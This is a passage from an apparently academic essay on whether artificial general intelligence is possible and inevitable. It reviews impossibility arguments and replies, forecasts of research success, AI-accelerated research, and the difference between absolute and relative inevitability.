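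Landgrebe and Smith claim that the results of even an approximate model of a complex system "will deviate exponentially from reality". Weather forecasts have this problem, because small errors in today's measurements grow until the forecast for a date a month away is useless. However, a good weather model still produces realistic weather for that date, with plausible storms in plausible places, even though it isn't the weather that will occur. Similarly, growing errors would prevent an AGI from predicting exactly what one woman in Leeds will say next Tuesday, but they may not matter if the AGI only has to say something sensible itself.

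Landgrebe and Smith often ask more of machines than anyone asks of people. They want self-driving cars to have the reliability of a mathematical proof, which human drivers lack. They warn that a program without an adequate model of language might miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question, but as Rapaport points out, people under pressure do that too.

Rapaport goes further and suggests that an incomplete model may be necessary. Brian Cantwell Smith argued in 1985 that every model leaves out most of the world, and that a thinker who tried to take everything in would be too overwhelmed to act. Rapaport illustrates this with the physicist Frank Wilczek's example of a hot-air balloon. A description of every atom of its gas would contain far more information than the pilot uses, and nearly all of it would be a distraction.

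Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models exist, and cite the mostly correct grammar of language models as an example. But they think a partial model isn't enough for intelligent behaviour, which needs the whole system, because brain diseases and drugs that disturb only part of it can severely impair a person's thinking. This is good evidence that a human brain needs most of its parts, but weaker evidence that every intelligent thing needs equivalents of them. Similarly, a bird with a broken wing can't fly, but that doesn't show that aircraft need flapping wings.

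Their conclusion is about behaviour, so if true, it would rule out AGI. But their best evidence concerns one method, statistical learning from a fixed body of past data. Rapaport thinks they may well be right that this method is not enough by itself, and he would combine it with programs that reason by explicit rules.

### A theorem about learning from people

Unlike Landgrebe and Smith, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists claims to have a proof like Turing's. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept for the sake of argument that human thinking is a kind of computation, and therefore that a program with human-like behaviour exists. But they argue that nobody could find it in a realistic amount of time.

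They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, trying to build a human-like AI from examples of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. Ingenia's working conditions are much better than any real engineer's. The examples contain no errors or bias, and Ingenia can draw as many as time allows. Ingenia can also use any machine-learning method for free, including ones nobody has invented yet. The program has to fit in the available memory, but Ingenia can buy more.

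The standard of success is also very low. Suppose a situation has 1,000 possible responses, 10 of which a person might give. A program that picked at random would give a human-like response 1 percent of the time. Ingenia's program only has to beat that figure by a margin, which may shrink as situations become more complex, though not too quickly. If a situation takes *n* binary digits to describe, the margin must be at least 1/*n*ᵈ for some fixed number *d*, once *n* is large enough. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, and the probability of meeting the standard may shrink in the same way.

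Van Rooij and colleagues claim that even this task is intractable. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as *n*² or *n*³. The time needed for an intractable problem can grow much faster. If the time doubled with each extra digit, a situation of 20 digits would take about a million steps, and one of 100 digits about 10³⁰.

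Their proof uses a different problem, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. You are given a supply of inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and promised that either some short, fast program predicts every label perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to say which is true. No efficient method can always do this, even though the two cases are so far apart.

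Suppose Ingenia had an efficient way to learn human-like behaviour. You could run it on Hirahara's problem by treating the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviour, then test the resulting program on fresh examples. You could repeat this several times to guard against bad luck. If the best program clearly beat guessing, a perfect program must exist; otherwise, there almost certainly isn't one. This would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, which nobody can do, so Ingenia's method can't exist.

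Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", which looks human-like only until someone tests it rigorously. They think the same applies to single abilities such as language or perception, because these too must work in an unlimited range of situations. Building the mind piece by piece wouldn't help, because if engineers could make all the pieces and join them efficiently, they would have an efficient way to make the whole.

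This is also why they deny that AGI is inevitable. They describe building AGI as a search for one object in a space of possibilities. They argue that anyone who says the search is bound to succeed in practice must at least have a procedure that finds the object in a realistic time, and they take their theorem to show that no such procedure exists. They quote the philosopher Jerry Fodor's remark that "possible in principle bakes no bread".

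### Whose behaviour did they prove hard to learn?

Hirahara's problem is not specifically about people, as van Rooij and colleagues acknowledge. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy thinks this is where the proof goes wrong. In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), he points out that when van Rooij and colleagues describe Ingenia's task, the examples show what people do, but in the proof the examples can follow any pattern that a computer can generate efficiently.

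Human behaviour has regularities that an arbitrary pattern need not have. People who play chess nearly always make legal moves, for example, and people who write English mostly follow its grammar. An efficient method for learning such behaviour might fail completely on Hirahara's inputs, in which case it would not solve his problem and there would be no contradiction.

Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by applying the proof to other tasks. The mathematics doesn't refer to people, so one could replace "human-like behaviour" with "recognising the objects in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs. The same reasoning would show that no computer could efficiently learn this task, yet neural networks learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from light ones, which is trivial.

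Guerzhoy argues that the proof establishes only that no efficient method can learn every pattern a computer can efficiently generate. Computer scientists have known this since the 1980s. Some patterns are designed to be hard to learn, such as the functions cryptographers use to scramble data. To rule out AGI this way, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard patterns.

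Language models provide some direct evidence that much human behaviour can be predicted better than chance. They learn to predict the next word of a text from the words before it. The text so far is a situation, the next word is something a person did in it, and the models do far better than a random choice from the dictionary. Writing is only one kind of behaviour, and predicting it falls well short of AGI. But Ingenia only has to do slightly better than chance, and van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems don't meet even that standard.

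They might try to repair the proof by arguing that human behaviour includes the hard patterns. With pen and paper, a person can in principle follow any algorithm, including one that scrambles data. Guerzhoy has two answers. If the examples include the person's written working, the pattern may be much easier to learn. If the examples leave it out, the task may no longer be a sensible one. For example, no machine could learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret, random key, but nobody would call that a failure of intelligence.

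Any repair would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of every learning method to favour some patterns over others. The networks that succeeded on ImageNet, for instance, detect the same small features anywhere in a picture, which suits photographs. A method needs some such bias to have much chance of learning anything complicated, and with the right biases it can learn quickly. Nobody knows which biases would suit AGI. Guerzhoy accepts that researchers may never find them, and disputes only the claim that this has been proved.

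He doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is feasible, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it is inevitable. Their criticism of people who treat "possible in principle" as "on its way" is therefore sound without the theorem. But they wanted to show that AGI is out of reach, and that argument depends on the theorem.

*Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem, published Guerzhoy's reply in 2026. His wider survey from the same year, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026), sorts sceptical arguments by the kind of limit involved. Some sceptics say that no computer could produce human-level language, others that it would take too long, and others that a network couldn't represent the necessary mechanism. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments really depend on the claim that a network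 couldn't learn the mechanism from a feasible amount of data. Van Rooij and colleagues make this kind of argument openly. Their theorem is about behaviour, but only behaviour produced by learning from samples of what people do.

Guerzhoy also questions the conjectures that all arguments from intractability depend on, such as P ≠ NP. This conjecture says roughly that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe it, but Guerzhoy thinks that people who regard the mind as physical should be careful about relying on it here. Physical processes on Earth have already produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them is an intractable problem, then either P = NP or something extremely unlikely happened, and Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt the conjecture.

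A third possibility is that evolution needed a large but feasible amount of computation to produce animals that could cope with life on Earth. Intractability describes how fast the required computation grows as a problem gets bigger, and evolution didn't have to solve the problem at every size. The same point weakens van Rooij and colleagues' conclusion. Even if they had proved that the computation needed to learn human-like behaviour grows very fast, they would still have to show that it is already too much for situations as complex as the ones people face.

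### Gödel's theorem and the Chinese room

The best-known mathematical argument against AI is older than any of these. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas in 1961, and later the physicist Roger Penrose in books of 1989 and 1994, argued that this separates minds from machines, because a computer follows formal rules and so can't prove some true statement that a human mathematician can see is true. *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* (2025) still lists this among the serious challenges to the idea that the mind is a computer. The standard reply is that the mathematician can see this only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody could know that about rules complicated enough to match a human mind. It is also unclear whether human reasoning is consistent. *Definitively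 Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) describes Gödel's theorem as a limit on infallible logic, and mathematicians make mistakes. Turing made a similar point in 1950, saying that people give wrong answers too often to feel very superior about a machine's limitations. Lucas and Penrose's argument does concern behaviour, since it is about which truths a machine could establish, but an AGI only has to do mathematics as well as fallible people do.

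In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a book of rules for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding a word. Searle argued that a computer running a program understands no more than the man does. He thought real understanding requires the causal powers of a brain, which a machine made of beer cans and windmills would lack even if it had the same structure and behaved in the same way. The usual reply is that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese although he doesn't. Rapaport instead asks what these causal powers are. Searle's answer, that they are the ones that can produce perception, understanding and learning, is circular. Rapaport says that if biologists ever identify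 the powers, engineers can find out whether a computer could have them too. But Searle's argument assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, so it gives no reason to think that a machine couldn't do everything an AGI has to do.

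## How continued research is supposed to lead to AI

Even if every proof that AGI is impossible fails, it doesn't follow that anyone will build one. The argument from continued research gets from "possible" to "achieved" in one step, its premise 3, that enough research achieves whatever is possible. Nick Bostrom's "completion conjecture" makes a similar claim about technology in general. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) splits the step into smaller ones, which makes it easier to see where it might fail. Condensed, the argument runs:

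1. Human brains show that human-level intelligence is physically possible.
2. Brains are probably not near the limit of what is possible, so something better is very likely possible too.
3. If such a thing is physically possible, people will very likely be able to build it at some point.
4. It would be extremely valuable, so people will have strong reasons to build it.
5. Therefore, people will probably build it.

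AI Impacts defines superhuman AI as a set of systems that together match people at virtually every task and greatly surpass them at some. Anyone who built superhuman AI would have built an AGI on the way, and the second step is unnecessary for AGI alone.

No single brain can do every job, which complicates the first step. If a brain has room for only one career's worth of knowledge, a machine that could do any career might need far more storage than a brain and cost far more to run. AI Impacts therefore uses the whole human population as its example. Together, people can do any task as well as the best person at it, and each task costs only one person's wages.

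### A waterfall and a scrambled message

Step 3 needs the most support, because many things are physically possible but still beyond anyone's ability. AI Impacts gives the example of Niagara Falls. Its water moved in one exact pattern over the last ten minutes, so that pattern is possible, but people may never be able to reproduce it. An engineer would first have to turn "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" into a list of where all the water should be. Even with the list, small errors in placing the water would grow until the copy no longer resembled the original.

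AI Impacts' other example is a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any message into a short code. Computing the code takes a fraction of a second. But with a good hash function whose codes are 256 binary digits long, finding a message that produces a given code would take around 10⁷⁷ guesses, even when we know such a message exists because someone has just computed the code from it.

AI Impacts thinks that these obstacles don't apply to AI, but gives little argument for this. The waterfall is the easier case to answer. Landscape gardeners build waterfalls all the time, and the task is hopeless only if the waterfall must match one exact pattern. Intelligence doesn't seem to need an exact pattern, since billions of people have brains that differ in detail and nearly all of them can talk, plan and learn.

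The hash function is harder to dismiss because its difficulty doesn't come from a need for precision. Any message with the right code will do, and anyone who had one could type it in. But changing one letter of a message changes the whole code, so a guesser never learns whether the guesses are getting closer. If building an AGI were like this, researchers could work forever without making progress. Van Rooij and colleagues believed they had proved that learning to behave like a person is similarly hopeless, but their proof covered arbitrary patterns, including scrambled ones, rather than human behaviour in particular.

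The history of AI since 2012 suggests that the search is not like this. Better training and more computing power have usually produced somewhat better systems, so researchers can tell when they are getting closer on a given task. AI Impacts argued in August 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, that since existing systems could already recognise images and write human-like language, it would be surprising if doing these things at a human level required completely different methods. Dreyfus would have called this the first-step fallacy. That objection had some force in 2022, but it has less now that the same family of methods has produced original mathematics and satisfactory freelance work.

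### What the money can buy

Step 4 is about incentives. AI Impacts estimates that AI that could do most jobs better or more cheaply than people would be worth at least as much as the world's labour market. It expects the creators of AI to keep a substantial part of that value, as other software companies do, although a valuable invention can earn its inventor nothing. It still calls this step "relatively uncertain", because social or legal consequences, such as a ban, could outweigh the profits.

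Incentives also lead people to fund research, but they don't guarantee discoveries. A cure for all cancers would be worth an enormous amount, and governments and companies have funded the search for decades without finding one. The value of AGI therefore doesn't support step 3. It makes step 5 likely only if step 3 is true, and only if the money lasts until the goal is within reach. Investors who expect a return within ten years won't fund a project that takes two hundred years.

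### Copying the brain

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gives two other arguments that people will be able to build AI, meaning a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. He expects this "before long", which he cautiously defines as within centuries.

One argument concerns brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's inner workings detailed enough to reproduce roughly how the brain behaves. Chalmers reasons that the brain is a machine, in that it consists of parts that interact according to physical laws, and that people will be able to emulate it before long. An emulation would behave much as a person does, so it would be an AI. He concludes that there will be AI unless a defeater, such as a disaster, intervenes.

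This argument avoids some of the usual objections. Roger Penrose thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer could reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer, so if brains use such processes, engineers could build a machine that uses them too. He avoids Searle's objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour. He takes more seriously the possibility that what the brain does depends partly on something non-physical that nobody could emulate, but he sees little evidence for this.

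The weak point is the claim that people will be able to emulate a brain. Chalmers supports it by saying that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as we like, and that biologists keep learning more with no limit in sight. The first reason concerns what is possible in principle and the second extends a trend, so neither addresses Landgrebe and Smith's objection that nobody could take the necessary measurements. Chalmers's low standard of success partly addresses it, since reproducing a person's approximate behaviour might require modelling the neurons but not every particle.

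Chalmers also admits that the line between lacking an ability and being prevented from using it is blurry. If emulating a brain needed more computing power than anyone could ever afford, we could say either that people lacked the ability or that a shortage of resources prevented them from using it. On the second description, his conclusion would still be true, but nobody would ever have an AI.

In an account of one of Chalmers's talks for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that Chalmers defined none of his terms and gave no reason for any of his premises. The published paper defines its terms and gives reasons for its premises, but the reasons are brief, and Chalmers writes that every path to AI "has proved surprisingly difficult to date". In 2010 he thought the chance of human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more than half,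 and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

### Repeating evolution

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out a selection effect that weakens this argument. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who can ask how easily it evolves lives on a planet where it did. So the fact that it evolved here can't, by itself, show that intelligence evolves easily.

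Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. Under one rule, the self-indication assumption, people should favour theories on which more observers exist. This supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, since that would fill the universe with observers, almost regardless of the biological evidence. Under rival rules the evidence matters more. For example, the selection effect guarantees that our own ancestors became intelligent, but not that other branches of the animal kingdom would independently evolve some of the same abilities. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that intelligence may still be exceedingly hard to evolve. However, the evidence rules out many particular explanations of why, so the evolutionary argument should make people somewhat more confident that AI is feasible.

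Even if intelligence evolved easily, engineers might not be able to copy evolution's method. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the world's animals have about 10²⁵ neurons in total. To simulate a billion years of such nervous systems in one year, a computer would have to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations a second. The fastest computer of the time performed 10¹⁶. A century of improvement at the rate they cite would only just reach the bottom of the range. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, which evolution never did, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be by a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

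The argument therefore depends on engineers being much better designers than evolution, and what evolution achieved is not evidence that they are. As Shulman and Bostrom observe, someone who is confident enough in engineers hardly needs the evolutionary argument.

Recent systems do provide some evidence. The Chinese news site Phoenix reports in *Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some of the most capable, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations in total. The least demanding version of the evolutionary simulation would take more than a trillion times as many. Engineers took a shortcut that evolution didn't have by training their systems on what intelligent beings had already written. This has produced a lot of progress, but it may not be enough to reach AGI.

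### When endless trying guarantees success

Someone who accepts that AGI is feasible may think that continued research will eventually produce it, because anything that can happen will happen if people try for long enough. Whether this is true depends on how the annual chance of success changes over time.

If the annual chance of success stays at 2 percent, the chance of a hundred failures in a row is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent. After two hundred years it is below 2 percent. If research never stops, success is certain in the mathematical sense that its probability gets as close to 100 percent as we like.

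Now suppose that the yearly chance of success again starts at 2 percent but shrinks by 3 percent of its value each year, to 1.94 percent in the second year and about 1.88 percent in the third. It never reaches zero, so success remains possible in every year. Yet the chance that researchers never succeed, even if they work forever, is about 51 percent. There is a 47 percent chance of success in the first century, and all later centuries together add less than 2 percentage points.

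The general rule is that success is guaranteed only if the annual chances add up to more than any limit. Write *p*₁ for the chance in the first year, *p*₂ for the chance in the second if the first year failed, and so on. The chance of never succeeding is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

Since 1 − *p* is never greater than e⁻ᵖ, this product is at most e⁻ˢ, where *S* is the sum of all the annual chances. If *S* grows without limit, as it does with a constant 2 percent chance, the product falls to zero. If *S* is finite and no single year is certain to succeed, some chance of permanent failure remains. The shrinking chance adds up to 0.02 ÷ 0.03, or two thirds, so the chance of permanent failure is at most e to the power of minus two thirds, or about 51 percent.

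The annual chance of success can shrink towards zero and still be large enough to make eventual success certain. This happens if the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, because 1/3 + 1/4 is more than a half, and so is the sum of the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. But if the annual chances are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the chance of never succeeding is exactly one half.

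Laplace's rule gives the first of these series, and so makes eventual success certain, because it assumes that the true annual chance of success is above zero and never changes. In the picture of the marker and the pebbles, the marker has no chance of landing exactly on the left end of the line, where the annual chance would be zero. The estimate falls after each failure because the observer grows more pessimistic, not because the task gets harder. Davidson's version, with its first-trial probability of 1/300, makes the same assumption.

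| Annual chance of success | Success within 100 years | Within 1,000 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 2% | 87% | almost 100% | 100% |
| Starts at 2%, shrinks by 3% a year | 47% | 49% | 49% |
| Laplace's rule | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Davidson's starting point of 1/300 | 25% | 77% | 100% |

The shrinking chance makes AI much more likely over the first century than Davidson's estimate does, but much less likely over all time. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast for this century and still disagree about whether AI is inevitable, and it would take a very long time to find out who was right.

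All of these figures assume that AI is feasible. Someone who thinks there is a 13 percent chance that AI is impossible can't be more than 87 percent sure that research will succeed, however long it lasts. Success could also take a very long time. A constant annual chance of one in a million guarantees eventual success, but it would take almost 700,000 years for the chance of success to reach 50 percent, which is longer than our species has existed.

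How the real annual chance changes depends on how research works. Research can be compared to trying fifty keys on a door that only one of them opens. If the person at the door puts each failed key aside, the chance rises from 1 in 50 to 1 in 49 and so on, and they will certainly get in by the fiftieth try. If they drop each key back into a bag and pick again at random, the chance stays at 1 in 50. If they try the likeliest keys first, the chance may fall with each attempt. Researchers learn from failed methods, sometimes forget and repeat them, and usually begin with the ideas that look most promising. They can also develop new methods, which is like adding keys to the original fifty.

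### Exponential growth and S-curves

The inventor Ray Kurzweil believes that progress accelerates, which would keep the annual chance from shrinking. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes his reasoning. Any single technology follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelling off. But each technology helps people build the next, whose curve is steeper, and together the curves add up to exponential growth. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns. He traces it to the Big Bang and expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

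Theodore Modis, a forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, replies that everything that grows under competition eventually reaches a limit. In his view, the growth Kurzweil considers exponential is part of one large S-curve that will level off.

The data can't easily settle this, because an S-curve and an exponential curve look nearly the same at the start. On the standard S-curve, growth slows in proportion to how much of the ceiling has been reached. At 1 percent of the ceiling, it is only 1 percent slower than exponential growth, and even at 10 percent the difference is easy to miss. Modis himself has had trouble estimating ceilings. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent of people. In the United States it is now around 92 percent, though he had warned that his figure was only notional.

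Kurzweil says that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. For AGI, how high they level off matters more. AI could follow an S-curve, as Modis expects, and still reach AGI if the curve levels off above human ability. If it levels off below, AGI would require a new method to take over, as in Kurzweil's cascade. According to his law, such a successor has usually appeared in the past, but the law doesn't identify the next one. Fisher and Severini object to both men's confidence that one kind of curve fits the whole of history.

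Economists have measured research productivity, which is closer to the annual chance. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, compared the rate of improvement in several fields with the amount of research behind it. Fisher and Severini report that the paper found research productivity may be halving about every thirteen years. Productivity fell in research on computer chips, farming and cancer.

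If a fixed number of researchers had a 2 percent chance of achieving AGI this year, and that chance halved every thirteen years, they would have a 68 percent chance of never achieving it. The number of researchers would have to grow by about 5.5 percent a year to keep the yearly chance at 2 percent. This is only an illustration, because Bloom and colleagues measured how fast existing technologies improve, not how likely people are to invent a new one. But it shows that continued research may never succeed if it stays the same size, even if it may be bound to succeed if it keeps growing. The number of human researchers can't grow by 5.5 percent a year forever, because eventually everyone would have to be one.

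### When machines do the research

AI systems could take over from human researchers as the source of that growth. There is good evidence that they have started to do so, and AI progress so far shows no sign of levelling off.

The algorithms used to build and train AI systems have improved quickly. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has access to the company's internal records. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains, though he still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for research.

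OpenAI has also published a measure of how well its models predict a fixed body of code before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) finds that the models' errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. If progress were following an S-curve and nearing its ceiling, the decline would have slowed. However, the faster decline has lasted less than a year, and the test covers only code from OpenAI's own files.

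The gains may also come from a source that could run out. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs made it only 3.7 times as efficient. Together, these gains come to about 44 times in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. That is far below sixfold, partly because small models don't benefit from methods that only work well at a large scale. Patel and Han point out that nobody is producing another internet, so this part of progress will stall if text written by AI turns out to be a poor substitute, though they have no particular reason to expect that.

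Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't necessarily mean more progress, so the evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks at the company looking for a better measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI.

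Both figures are uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. Researchers need computing to test their ideas, and Anthropic has been giving them more of it. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power of 0.55 times research computing to the power of 0.45. Doubling the labour alone, whether human or AI, speeds up progress by only about 46 percent. After accounting for the added computing, AI's share of the acceleration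 falls below half. If this is right, AI can't replace growth in the other resources, and a shortage of chips or electricity would slow research however many AI researchers there were.

Some people expect that AI will eventually improve itself without needing more chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that the outcome depends on *r*, the growth rate of algorithms' efficiency divided by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and progress explodes. If *r* is below 1, AI gets better at finding new ideas more slowly than those ideas get harder to find, and progress slows down.

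Measuring *r* is hard because some algorithms help much more when developers train larger models. Davidson gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes a small model 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one 4 times as efficient. If developers discover the method and then build much larger models, they will record a fourfold gain, though most of it required the extra computing. Davidson thinks the resulting error is probably small, but says AI companies would have to publish more data to settle it. *r* describes what happens after AI has taken over the research. AI that could do all of that work would already be close to AGI, so *r* matters more for how far AI would surpass human ability than for whether it reaches that level.

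Faster research makes AGI more likely to arrive soon, but not necessarily more likely to arrive at all. In the example where the chance starts at 2 percent and shrinks by 3 percent, suppose it shrinks with each year's worth of work rather than each calendar year. If AI doubles the pace of work, researchers reach the same 49 percent chance of success in half the time, but they also run out of promising ideas twice as fast. To raise the total, AI would have to produce ideas that people would never have had, or make it practical to test ones they would never have tried. The new mathematical proofs suggest that AI can do some of this, at least in a field where a computer can check the answers.

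### Inventions that more than one person made

The history of invention seems to support inevitability more directly. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace both arrived at natural selection, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both designed a telephone. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and argued that inventions appear when a culture has the necessary parts and knowledge, whether or not any particular genius is born. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that discovery by more than one person is the normal pattern in science, and that many cases go unseen because scientists abandon their work when somebody else publishes first.

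These cases are good evidence that few inventions depend on one person. If Bell had never worked on the telephone, people would still have had telephones. But the list includes only things that people did invent, so it can't show how common it is for a possible invention never to be made.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton argued that chance could account for much of the pattern. Suppose there are a thousand possible inventions, and inventors make a thousand attempts, each producing one of them at random. About 368 of the inventions will be made once, about 264 more than once, and about 368 never. A historian would find that more than 40 percent of the inventions that were made had been made more than once, and might well conclude that inventions are inevitable, even though over a third of the possible ones were never made.

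Independent inventors are also less independent than they seem. Measure for Measure's *Multiple discoveries and the nature of scientific knowledge* (2024) points out that scientists in the same field have learned the same theories and use the same instruments, so it is not surprising that they reach the same result. They may all be exploring one part of what could be discovered and leaving other parts untouched. The newsletter is mainly about whether science had to produce the theories it did, and it concludes that repeated discoveries don't settle that question.

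Shared knowledge can lead people to the same mistake, too. Inventors in many countries independently designed perpetual motion machines, often with the same unbalanced wheel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have likewise built systems of broadly similar ability, from largely the same published research. If any one of them had never existed, the others would probably have built much the same thing. But if their common approach can't reach AGI, all three will fail for the same reason.

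## Absolute and relative inevitability

People who call AI inevitable sometimes mean that nothing could keep AGI from arriving, and sometimes only that it will arrive if research continues. The second claim could be true even if AGI never arrives, because research might stop. The two claims have no standard names.

AI is *absolutely inevitable* if it arrives in every possible future, whatever people do. It is *relatively inevitable* if it arrives in every possible future that meets a stated condition, such as research continuing. For example, a passenger on the train from London to Edinburgh is bound to reach Edinburgh if she stays on until the last stop. Her arrival is only relatively inevitable, because she can get off at York.

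Logicians write □ for "in every open future". If R stands for "research continues" and A for "AI arrives", the two claims are:

- Relative inevitability: □(R → A)
- Absolute inevitability: □A

The second doesn't follow from the first, because research may stop in some open futures. Adding the premise that research will in fact continue gives only A, the prediction that AI will arrive, and plenty of things happen that people could have prevented. To reach □A, we also need □R, the claim that research continues in every open future.

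This mistake is easy to make in ordinary English. In "if research continues, AI must arrive", the word "must" is next to "arrive" but describes the link between the two halves of the sentence. The argument from continued research has only the premise that research will continue, which is weaker than the premise that it must. So even if all the argument's premises are true, they show that AI will arrive but don't settle whether people could prevent it.

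If the laws of physics fix everything in advance, only one future is open, and whatever happens in it is inevitable, including the colour of the next car to pass your house. In this sense AI is no more inevitable than anything else that happens. It still differs from the sunrise, which happens whatever people do, because an AGI arrives only if somebody builds it. Someone who thinks AI is absolutely inevitable therefore has to claim that a future in which everyone stops trying isn't open. This is a claim about governments, companies and researchers, and no result in computer science could establish it.

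The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem makes a similar distinction that allows for degrees. Kinzel's *State of the field* explains that Ben-Menahem calls a historical outcome inevitable to the extent that different starting conditions would have led to it anyway. By this measure, the arrival of AGI might depend very little on which company is ahead today and a great deal on whether there is a nuclear war.

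### The completion conjecture

The best-known conditional claim about technology in general is Nick Bostrom's technological completion conjecture. In the version he gives in *The Future of Humanity* (2009), people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, as long as scientific and technological development doesn't "effectively cease". He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How you pour determines where the first piles form, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills up.

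The condition is that science and technology as a whole continue, not AI research in particular. Bostrom thinks people would eventually obtain even a neglected capability, because general progress would make a tiny effort enough.

He points out that the conjecture could be false in two ways. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but so difficult that people would never develop it, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop a technology but never do so, even though other research continues. For example, the world might permanently ban AI but keep improving medicines and aircraft. Someone who accepts the conjecture can still expect no AI if they think all research will end first.

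If a project needs a thousand hard steps and people can manage each of them, they can eventually finish it, so this kind of difficulty doesn't defeat the conjecture. Bostrom says the real obstacle would be an enormously complex system that tolerates no errors and that nobody could build by trial and error or from separately tested parts. He thinks such barriers are unlikely to keep humanity near its present condition permanently, because they would have to block biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. This argument gives less support to the inevitability of AGI, because a barrier in one field could be enough to block it. But developers have made today's AI systems largely by trial and error, so there is little sign of such a barrier so far.

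EA Forum's *Technological completion conjecture* states the idea more loosely, claiming that people will eventually obtain all the technological capabilities that physics allows. This can't be literally true. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, points out that intelligent life has finite resources and time, while the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts. For example, if a machine has 300 parts and each can be one of two types, there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible designs. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody will ever build most of even these fairly simple machines.

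Sandberg calls this complaint "uninteresting", and it does little to weaken Bostrom's version, which covers only important basic capabilities. For example, a civilisation can calculate without building every possible calculator. But Sandberg's restatement changes the claim. He asks whether an advanced civilisation could achieve every significant capability, or would be able to achieve a missing one if anyone needed or wanted it. A civilisation that knew how to build an AGI and chose not to would meet this condition, so the conjecture might be true in Sandberg's sense even if AGI is never built.

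He also thinks that some possible technologies could end the world, and that this gives people good reason to work together to stop the conjecture from coming true. If they could do that, the conjecture does not support absolute inevitability.

### What counts as a defeater

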